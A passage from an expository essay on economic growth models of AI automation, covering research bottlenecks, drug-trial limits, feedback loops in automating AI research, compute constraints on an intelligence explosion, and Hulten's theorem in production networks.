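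Jones and Tonetti have not replied to Coey in print, but the March 29 version partly answers the complaint about relying on the past, because it adds the computer-sector case to the single calibration in Jones's February slides. Jones and Tonetti call the two calibrations extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of both. In the May slides, Jones argues for slow change by citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

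Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster calibration is far too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The main reason is a forecast that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, but Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by around 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires.

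The evidence is stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor cites the evaluation organization METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and argues that the same trend will extend to robots. The trend has continued, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the claim about robots is an extrapolation.

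Bayesian Investor also says that the date of human-level robots probably explains almost the entire disagreement with Jones about growth. A rough calculation with Jones and Tonetti's numbers shows that the date matters, but so does the rate at which machines improve. Suppose machines can do every task from 2030, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year, as at the start of their simulations. Suppose also that people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines then improve by 10% a year, as in the computer-sector case, growth reaches about 26% by 2040, not far from Bayesian Investor's forecast. If they improve by 4% a year, as in the business-sector case, it reaches only 11%.

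## Research steps that still need people

Jones and Tonetti's simulations have no separate set of research tasks, so research speeds up along with the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues instead apply the task model to research. Machines already sequence genomes and analyze data, while people still do much of the work of choosing questions and running trials. If these tasks are complements, the ones left to people can limit how fast new technology arrives, even when machines do everything else almost for free.

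### How existing knowledge affects discovery

In this version of the model, people make all the goods, output per worker equals the level of technology, A, and all capital goes into research. An idea production function gives the new technology that research adds each year:

new technology = A^φ × F(B·K, C·S)

K is the capital stock and S is the number of researchers. F is the CES function from the model of goods production. B and C again measure how productive capital and labor are, but β is now the share of research tasks that are automated.

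The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Dividing the formula by A gives

growth of technology = F(B·K, C·S) / A^(1−φ)

Each time technology doubles, maintaining its growth rate requires 1.4 times as much research input if φ is 0.5, twice as much if φ is 0, and eight times as much if φ is −2. If φ is 1, the required input stays the same.

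Aghion and colleagues do not estimate φ, but they cite evidence that innovation is becoming harder on average, which suggests that φ is low. One possible cause is that each researcher can master only a shrinking share of human knowledge. AI might ease this problem by absorbing much more of that knowledge. Another possible cause is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, and a better researcher would not change which ideas there are to find.

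### One round of automation

Suppose machines' share of research tasks rises from 50% to 75% and stays there. At σ = 0.5, this raises C from 4 to 16. As the economy grows, capital becomes abundant relative to researchers, so in the long run only C·S limits research, and the same researchers produce four times as much as they would have at 50%.

If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year without the change. With the change, it grows by 8% a year at first, but each advance makes that rate harder to maintain. Growth falls to 3.7% after 50 years and 2.8% after 100, and eventually returns to 2%. Technology ends up 16 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. If φ were −2, it would end up only 59% more advanced.

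Growth returns to its old rate because both σ and φ are below 1. If φ were 1, a single round of automation would raise growth permanently. The same would happen if σ were 1, because capital, which the economy can keep adding, would become permanently more important in research. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating capital could make growth explode without further automation. Aghion and colleagues consider this one reason to focus on σ below 1.

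### Continuing automation

If machines instead take over a fraction x of the remaining research tasks every year, C grows at x/(1 − σ) a year, as it does when machines take over tasks in goods production. Long-run growth is then

growth of technology = (x/(1−σ) + growth in researchers) / (1−φ)

With σ at 0.5, x at 1%, φ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the formula gives a growth rate of 2%/0.5, or 4% a year. Without automation, growth would eventually stop. Automation sustains it by concentrating the same researchers on fewer tasks.

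The formula holds only if capital grows faster than effective research labor, C·S. In the long run, capital and total output both grow at the growth rate of technology plus that of the population. In the example, capital grows by 4% a year and effective research labor by 2%, so the condition holds. With a constant or growing population, the condition holds whenever φ is above 0.

The condition can fail when φ is negative. Suppose φ is −2, the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1% a year, and σ and x stay the same. Effective research labor grows by 3%, and the formula gives technology growth of 3%/3, or 1%. But capital would then grow by only 2%, more slowly than effective research labor, so capital would become the scarce research input.

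Research then grows only as fast as capital, so three times the growth rate of technology must equal that rate plus 1%, which gives 0.5% a year. Without automation, technology would grow by 0.33% a year. An x of 0.25% is enough to raise this to 0.5%, and faster automation makes no difference in the long run.

The cube in Jones and Tonetti's idea production function also corresponds to a φ of −2, but they measure ideas in a different unit, so a 1% increase in their stock of ideas eventually raises output per person by 2.9% instead of 1%. When ideas are measured by their effect on output, φ is close to 0, and at φ = 0 the condition holds as long as the population grows.

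### When research produces an explosion

If machines do every research task, researchers no longer limit discovery, and new technology is K × A^φ. Suppose for a moment that capital and technology grow at the same rate. With φ above 0, more technology then makes technology grow faster. It pulls ahead of capital, which raises output and saving, so capital grows faster too and speeds up research again. Aghion and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date. In a simplified version, where capital keeps pace with technology, the wait is

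years to infinite output = 1 / (φ × initial growth rate)

At φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 4% a year, this is 50 years. The full model takes longer because capital lags behind.

By contrast, if φ is −2 and the population grows 1% a year, fully automating research gives growth of only 0.5% a year, the same as when capital was scarce. This assumes that people still make all the goods. If machines made them too, each advance in technology would also speed up capital accumulation, and growth could explode even at φ = −2.

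With a Cobb-Douglas function, partial automation can be enough. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% for given inputs, and that machines do a share α of goods tasks and a share β of research tasks. With constant numbers of workers and researchers, output becomes infinite at a finite date if

β > (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

If α is one third, growth can explode only if machines do more than a third of research tasks when φ is 0.5, and more than two thirds when φ is 0. When φ is −0.5 or below, even automating every research task is not enough. When σ is below 1, partial automation cannot cause an explosion at any φ below 1, because the tasks left to researchers eventually limit research output.

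Research that still needs people can also slow down because firms lose the incentive to pay for it. In an extension by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If new innovations replace old ones almost immediately, the second step stops being worth paying for, and growth tapers off. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a milder version of this effect. As machines take over more research tasks, firms may first attempt more radical innovations and then retreat to incremental ones, because competitors would soon displace a radical one. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrows by almost 5%.

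### What AI adds to a fixed research budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets long-run growth aside and calculates how much faster a lab with a fixed budget could make progress. If AI makes some tasks free, the lab spends its whole budget on the rest, and

new rate of progress / old rate = (1 / cost share of remaining tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent is the same as in the earlier formula for free tasks when all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, but here money moves instead of workers. In US and OECD data, about two thirds of research spending goes to labor, so Jones uses one third as the share for machines and other non-labor inputs. The table applies the formula to these shares.

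| Tasks that become free | Remaining cost share | Speedup at σ = 0.5 | Speedup at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those machines do now | 83% | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| All of those machines do now | 67% | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 33% | 9 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 | 48 |

The first row matters because much of the non-labor spending pays for things AI cannot replace, such as microscopes, particle accelerators, materials and buildings. As a result, even infinitely good AI speeds up progress by only 44% unless it also takes over work from researchers.

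Jones calls AI transformative in a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to do a little more than half of researchers' current tasks to achieve this, however good it is at them. If AI does 60% of the tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, and if it does 80%, about 10 times. At σ = 0.3, even infinitely productive machines would have to do 70%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By Jones's calculation at σ = 0.5, such a country would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the researchers' tasks had to be done outside a computer.

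The evidence for a σ of 0.5 in research comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated production functions for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found a σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study compares teams made up of different people, so it is less informative about whether plentiful computation can make up for scarce experiments.

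Jones also argues that σ must be low because a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, and economics has not sped up nearly as much. The argument would be more convincing if matrix inversion had been a large part of the cost of economic research. Even at σ = 1, a ten-million-fold improvement in a task that accounts for 1% of costs would speed up progress by only about 17%.

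These multiples apply to a single field, but the economy combines many. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because the Baumol effect then pulls total growth toward the growth rate of the fields that improve slowly.

Smaller gains could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if TFP growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times. But this assumes that the faster growth lasts. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for the economy as a whole, in which case a one-time improvement in research raises growth only temporarily.

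### Mathematics after the proofs of 2026

Jones expected AI to have its largest effects in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is reasoning. Suppose the tasks that AI cannot do account for 5% of costs in one field and 80% in another. If all other tasks become free and σ is 0.5, progress becomes 400 times as fast in the first field and 1.6 times as fast in the second.

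Mathematical research has since become much faster. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that its AI had produced from about 4,000 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. On average, each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The AI therefore did much of the checking as well as the discovery.

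On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

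People do not yet understand the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one mathematician almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Whether people are still a bottleneck in mathematics therefore depends on its purpose, because they hardly limit the discovery of which statements are true but do limit how quickly anyone can learn from the proofs.

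Human understanding could also determine how soon the results become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, which include a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. He is sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them, but adds that people could also leave the understanding and application to AI. That would automate another of the remaining tasks.

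Progress has been uneven even among fields that need no laboratory. In August, before the autumn proofs, METR compared rates of discovery in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL had disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of a chess program and the speed of optimization software. It suggests possible reasons for the difference, including heavier spending on finding vulnerabilities and AI companies keeping their own algorithms secret. A field whose work consists largely of reasoning will therefore not necessarily progress faster.

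### Research that waits for experiments and trials

AI has made the early steps of drug development cheaper, but companies still have to test each drug on people. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, explains that finding a molecule that binds to a target is only part of finding a drug. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that the review calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at identifying candidates, but these still face the same difficulty as other drugs in Phase 2 trials, where companies first find out whether a drug seems to work.

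The next table gives figures that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* attributes to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how many drugs have to enter each phase for one to pass Phase 3.

| Phase | People in the trial | Duration | Drugs that move on | Drugs entering per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | 16 |
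| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 11 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 4 |

Even if AI could design a promising drug instantly, the three phases of clinical trials would take roughly two to seven years. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Its developers also used physics-based simulation, however, and the label "AI-discovered" is contested. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about the newest AI systems, because drugs now late in trials come from work done years ago.

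Older data also suggest that more drug candidates do not automatically lead to more medicines. Formation Bio, a drug developer, reports in its blog post *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drugs in development doubled while FDA approvals stayed at several dozen a year. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a fast car gets through no sooner than a slow one.

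Jones's formula may overstate the gains in such a field because it assumes that a lab can use savings on other tasks to do more of the scarce task. Extra money can pay for more trials, but it cannot make a drug's effects appear sooner in patients. If trials and other unautomated tasks make up 80% of costs and the savings cannot speed them up at all, the gain at σ = 0.5 falls from 56% to 25%.

AI could still relieve the bottleneck by choosing better drugs to test. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, and the other pass rates stayed the same, companies would need half as many drugs in the first two phases for each success. To do this, AI would have to predict better what a drug will do in the human body, and Primack and Rychlewski cite a lack of suitable data on cells as the main obstacle. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor they quote, expects AI to transform the industry once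 better data is available, and wants regulatory reform to speed up development. Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor, fears that AI will mostly help with statistics and paperwork, while companies still have to recruit and monitor patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

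## Feedback between research fields and the automation of AI research

A field that has to wait for experiments can still speed up if other fields give it better tools. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a growth model around these effects between fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model is the main challenge from within growth theory to the view that weak links will keep growth gradual, because feedback loops that could not cause explosive growth individually may do so together.

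### How the loops add up

Better software lets each chip do more AI work, better hardware makes chips cheaper, and a larger economy buys more of them. AI can use the extra capacity to do research in every field and produce goods, which further improves software and hardware and grows the economy.

In general, growth explodes if the dominant eigenvalue of a particular matrix is above 1. Each entry in the matrix measures how much a 1% improvement in one technology speeds up further advances in that technology or another. The dominant eigenvalue is the constant factor by which a small improvement is eventually multiplied each time the matrix is applied.

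A simplified version shows where the strength comes from. Suppose AI does a share β of the tasks that people do today, the same in every sector, and tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Let r be the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research on it rises by 1%. Then 1% more AI labor eventually leads to a further increase in AI labor of

β × (1 + r for general research / labor share + r for hardware + r for software) percent

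The table uses a labor share of 0.65 and round values for r. The value for general research is ⅓, as in Jones and Tonetti's idea production function. The value for hardware is 5, close to what Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 for computer chips, and the value for software is 1.

| Work that AI does | Contribution to the sum in parentheses |
|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 |
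| General research | 0.5 |
| Hardware research | 5 |
| Software research | 1 |

The contributions add up to 7.5, so growth explodes if β is above 1/7.5, or 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the four economists about the paper, reports the same threshold and finds that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's growth rate, compared with 7% in the simplified version. In the simplified version, growth rises steeply near the threshold, from 1.5 times its original rate when AI does 5% of tasks to 3.6 times at 10% and about nine times at 12%.

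Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. According to the column, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in goods production. The simplified version gives a ratio of five, and cannot produce both a ratio of ten and a threshold of 13%.

If AI did every task in software research and nothing else, growth would explode only if r for software were above 1. With 5% automation in the other sectors, the remaining loops contribute 0.33, so an r of 0.67 is enough. In a simple simulation of this case, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years. But close to the threshold, an explosion can take many decades.

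### When automation outruns bottlenecks

All these thresholds assume Cobb-Douglas, so the tasks left to people never cap output. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks are important, and the thresholds would not hold if the model included them. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labor for 13% of research tasks would raise research effort by only 32%, even if all the freed researchers moved to the other 87%.

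They argue that automation can offset the bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough. A constant automation rate, x, leads only to steady growth, so better technology has to speed up automation itself. Suppose σ is 0.5 and every doubling of technology halves the tasks left to researchers. The same researchers can then support four times as much research. This outpaces the rising difficulty of discovery as long as φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery, is above −1 and AI labor stays plentiful. Whether a doubling of technology automates half of the remaining tasks is an empirical question, and the best data so far come from AI research.

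### Computing power for experiments

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If this computing power and researchers' thinking are complements, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine what happens if AI becomes as good as human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. In this scenario, better algorithms let companies run more AI researchers on the same chips.

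Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power for experiments and thinking. The conditions for an explosion are

- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 if σ is 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

where γ is the weight of computing power in research and λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, progress explodes in the first case but not in the other two. When σ is below 1, it can explode only if a constant number of human researchers could already have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

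Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their use of computing power per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 makes the two inputs good substitutes. But experiments may have to grow with the largest models, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. When Whitfill and Wu instead measure computing power by the number of experiments it allows at the scale of the largest models, they get −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, so this estimate is effectively zero.

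The same data can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training run becomes 100 times as big, and a company uses 100 times as much computing power per researcher. A tenfold fall in the price has raised the use of computing 100-fold, so σ is 2. But a full-scale experiment needs 100 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it now costs ten times as much. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

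The table gives the main estimates and some of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

| Sample or method | σ with raw computing power | σ with full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes due to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar across the checks, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. A σ of 0.89 would still limit research much less than a σ near zero. If thinking accounted for half of research costs and became unlimited, research effort could rise about 300-fold at a σ of 0.89, compared with twofold at 0.5.

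The main estimates use only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They warn that the estimate for full-scale experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

Small experiments might remain informative. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But a one-time improvement in extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck. If experiments a thousandth of full size became sufficient, researchers could run 1,000 times as many, and the number would then be fixed again unless extrapolation kept improving.

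### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI can replace human thinking in research, leaving experiments out of the model. The model has complementary research tasks, a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

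Without more people or chips, progress can keep accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI labor over more tasks, as in the economy described earlier, where automation stopped raising output once machines did 75% of tasks.

The two conditions are

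efficiency growth / growth of research effort > 1

x / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The growth of research effort is the rate at which companies expanded research while making past progress. If efficiency grew faster than research effort, each round of progress provides more AI labor than the next round requires. In the capability condition, x/(1 − σ) is again the growth made possible by concentrating people on fewer tasks.

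Tadepalli expresses growth rates as logarithms, so the estimated 2.5-fold annual increase in efficiency counts as 0.92. Research effort, measured by staff numbers, grew at 0.86, so the efficiency ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

No one has measured x directly for AI research. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023. Like Korinek and Suh, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, here for how long tasks take people. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Excluding the part of the trend due to larger training runs gives an x of 1.16, so software progress alone removes 69% of the remaining human tasks every year. With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is about 3.5.

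Figures from Anthropic suggest a slower pace. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of decline of 0.70 a year. The time horizon implies a rate of 2.5 before the adjustment for larger training runs. If the same adjustment applies to Anthropic's figures, the capability ratio is just below 1. Five months is a short period, and companies may take time to hand over work that AI can already do, but the capability condition looks much less secure than a ratio of 3.5 suggests.

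Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an acceleration. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency is by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produce a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

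A ratio barely above 1 would also have little effect for a long time. In the long-run formula, if total research to date grows tenfold, a ratio of 1.07 makes progress only 17% faster. A ratio of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite for returns to AI research, makes it about eight times as fast.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also ask when AI could accelerate its own progress, but measure its contribution to research without dividing the work into tasks. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

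return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research equals the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the spending-weighted growth of research inputs, including researchers and computing power. The next table gives some of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected.

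| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Grows 2-fold to 3-fold a year |
| Total number of chips | Grows 3.3-fold a year |
| Researchers' share of the cost of training models | About one third |
| Part of OpenAI's research and development computing outside final training runs, 2024 | 90% |
| Computing power for running AI researchers | No data |

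Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as necessary, and an initial 1% improvement adds up to a total of 2.5% over repeated rounds.

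Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the feedback loop has been getting stronger. Better data could also change the answer. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the return to research roughly doubles and the required gain falls by about half. If the 15% threshold is based on the low end of the range, it would fall to about 7%, which AI has already passed.

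Counting computing power as a research input could also overturn Tadepalli's efficiency result. If a third of spending goes to staff and the rest to chips growing 3.3-fold a year, research inputs grow at 1.08 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.85.

The 90% figure also raises doubts about Whitfill and Wu's data. It implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for other research and development as for final training runs, whereas in their source, research used a third as much as training in the same year. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong but constant ratio of research to training compute would not bias their estimates of σ, but it is hard to know how the ratio changed over ten years when the sources disagree so much about one of them.

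### Time for each generation

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all of AI research and no other bottlenecks appeared, returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But large training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that capabilities can become infinite at a finite date only if the time each generation of AI takes rapidly approaches zero. In the earlier example of a Type II explosion, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years because each took half as long as the one before.

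A minimum time per generation rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast. Suppose each generation takes three months and the improvement doubles every time, from 2-fold to 4-fold to 8-fold and so on. After two years, capabilities would be about 69 billion times their original level. Companies might also shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training.

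Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also questions the assumption that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. This requires dividing research into an ever-growing number of useful projects that people or machines can carry out at the same time. Epoch AI considers that implausible, but still expects automated research to lead to an explosion.

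### What uneven success shows about bottlenecks

AI is much better at some research tasks than at others. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The contrast between the two results suggests that the type of task may matter too, although differences in length could explain some of it.

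The bottleneck depends on how much of researchers' time each task takes as well as on how often AI succeeds at it, so even exact success rates would not be enough to identify it. Suppose research consisted only of monitoring training runs and writing code, in fixed proportions. AI succeeds at 80% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, and people do the rest. If monitoring took 90% of researchers' time, they would still have to do about 26% of their original work, and research could become 3.9 times as fast. If coding took 90%, they would still have to do 70% of their work, and research could become 1.4 times as fast.

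A person does not always need to do a task just because AI often fails at it. If checking the result takes little work, AI can try again, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of chained tasks. But a person would still need to do a task that AI fails for the same reason every time. High success rates can overstate what AI can do, because researchers choose which tasks to give it and may keep the hardest ones for themselves.

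Scarce tasks can limit progress inside AI systems, as they limit output in the wider economy, even when other tasks are abundant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of a system's total computation. If AI reduces one process's computation to zero, efficiency only doubles. Progress in AI could therefore come in spurts, with a fast period ending once the easily improved parts use little of the remaining computation. Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to work that computers can check easily, such as optimizing algorithms, and do little for the rest of the economy.

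Task-level data would be more informative if companies published success rates along with the time and money each task takes. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but has released only the totals.

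## Small suppliers in production networks

Firms buy many of the tasks they depend on from other firms. A carmaker buys steel, the steelmaker buys electricity, and the power company buys trucks from the carmaker. A weak link in one industry can therefore hold back industries that never deal with it directly. These links are easier to study than tasks inside a firm, because national accounts record what industries buy from one another.

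### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem, the 1978 rule behind many estimates of AI's effects, also holds when industries buy from one another. For a small change,

GDP gain = productivity gain in an industry × (the industry's sales / GDP)

Sales here include sales to other firms, so the ratios of sales to GDP for all industries add up to more than 1. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology used to produce goods whose sales equal a fifth of GDP. If the technology becomes 10% less productive, GDP falls by about 2%.

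The rule assumes an efficient economy, in which every input already goes where it adds the most. When one industry improves, its customers change what they buy and some workers change jobs, but if the improvement is small, these shifts add almost nothing to the direct saving. It therefore doesn't matter who buys the industry's product or how easily they could replace it.

Large changes to two suppliers with similar sales can have different effects on output. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Losing most electricity production would do more damage than losing most of Walmart, because other shops could serve most of Walmart's customers, while factories, hospitals and shops would all struggle without power. By Hulten's theorem, the damage would be the same, because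 their sales are about the same.

### A two-sector example

Suppose that power plants use only labor, and that all other firms use labor and electricity. Electricity sales are 4% of GDP, and σ between electricity and labor is 0.5. The table shows how GDP changes when power plants become more or less productive. The second column applies Hulten's theorem to changes of any size, which is correct only if σ is 1.

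| Productivity of power plants | Hulten's theorem | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 90% | −8.8% | −15.3% | −26.5% |
| Falls by 50% | −2.7% | −3.2% | −3.8% |
| Falls by 10% | −0.42% | −0.43% | −0.44% |
| Rises by 10% | +0.38% | +0.37% | +0.36% |
| Doubles | +2.8% | +2.4% | +2.0% |
| Rises tenfold | +9.6% | +5.7% | +3.7% |
| Rises without limit | No limit | +8.5% | +4.2% |

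Hulten's theorem is accurate enough for any practical purpose when the change is 10%. For a 90% fall, the actual loss is three times what the theorem predicts if workers cannot move to the power plants. For a tenfold rise, the actual gain is less than half the predicted gain.

The theorem is inaccurate here because it holds electricity's share of GDP at 4%. If workers stay where they are, a 90% fall in electricity productivity raises that share to 29%, so each further loss of electricity reduces GDP much more. After a tenfold rise in productivity, the share is only 0.4%, and more electricity adds little to GDP.

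Baqaee and Farhi add a second-order term to Hulten's theorem to capture this change in the share. In the case where workers stay, the corrected formula is

change in log GDP ≈ λ·a + ½ · λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ) · a²

where λ is electricity's initial share and a is the change in the logarithm of its productivity. Because a is squared, the second term has the same sign for good and bad shocks. It is negative when σ is below 1, which makes losses larger and gains smaller. When productivity halves, the formula gives a fall in GDP of 3.6%, close to the exact 3.8%. If workers can move, σ − 1 replaces 1 − 1/σ. At σ = 0.5 this halves the correction, because extra workers at the power plants partly make up for their lower productivity.

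The correction also depends on how many industries use the input. A shortage of a small supplier's product does the most damage when nearly all industries need it. Suppose instead that only a tenth of industries use electricity and that it makes up 40% of their costs, so its sales are still 4% of GDP. When power becomes scarce, consumers can buy more from the other industries. If σ between the products of different industries is 2 and workers can move between industries, the second-order term becomes slightly positive, and output falls slightly less than Hulten's theorem predicts.

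If negative shocks reduce output more than equally large positive shocks raise it, fluctuations lower average output. Baqaee and Farhi simulate this with data on 88 US industries, assuming that workers cannot change industry. Shocks of the size that industries experience in a year lower average output by about 0.2%, and shocks of the size they experience over four years lower it by 1.3%. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) derives a similar result and concludes that more varied suppliers and more interchangeable inputs would permanently raise average productivity.

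### The oil shocks and the Baumol effect

The oil crises of the 1970s show how quickly a small supplier's share can grow. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972 and $37 at its peak in 1980. Over the years 1972 to 1979, spending on it rose from 1.8% to 7.6% of world GDP. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell by 13% relative to its trend. With the initial share, the loss of world output is

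1.8% × 13% = 0.23%

With the average of the initial and final shares, which accounts for the second-order term, it is

4.7% × 13% = 0.61%

Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the 13% is open to dispute, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it. They leave out the further losses that would follow if people worked and invested less.

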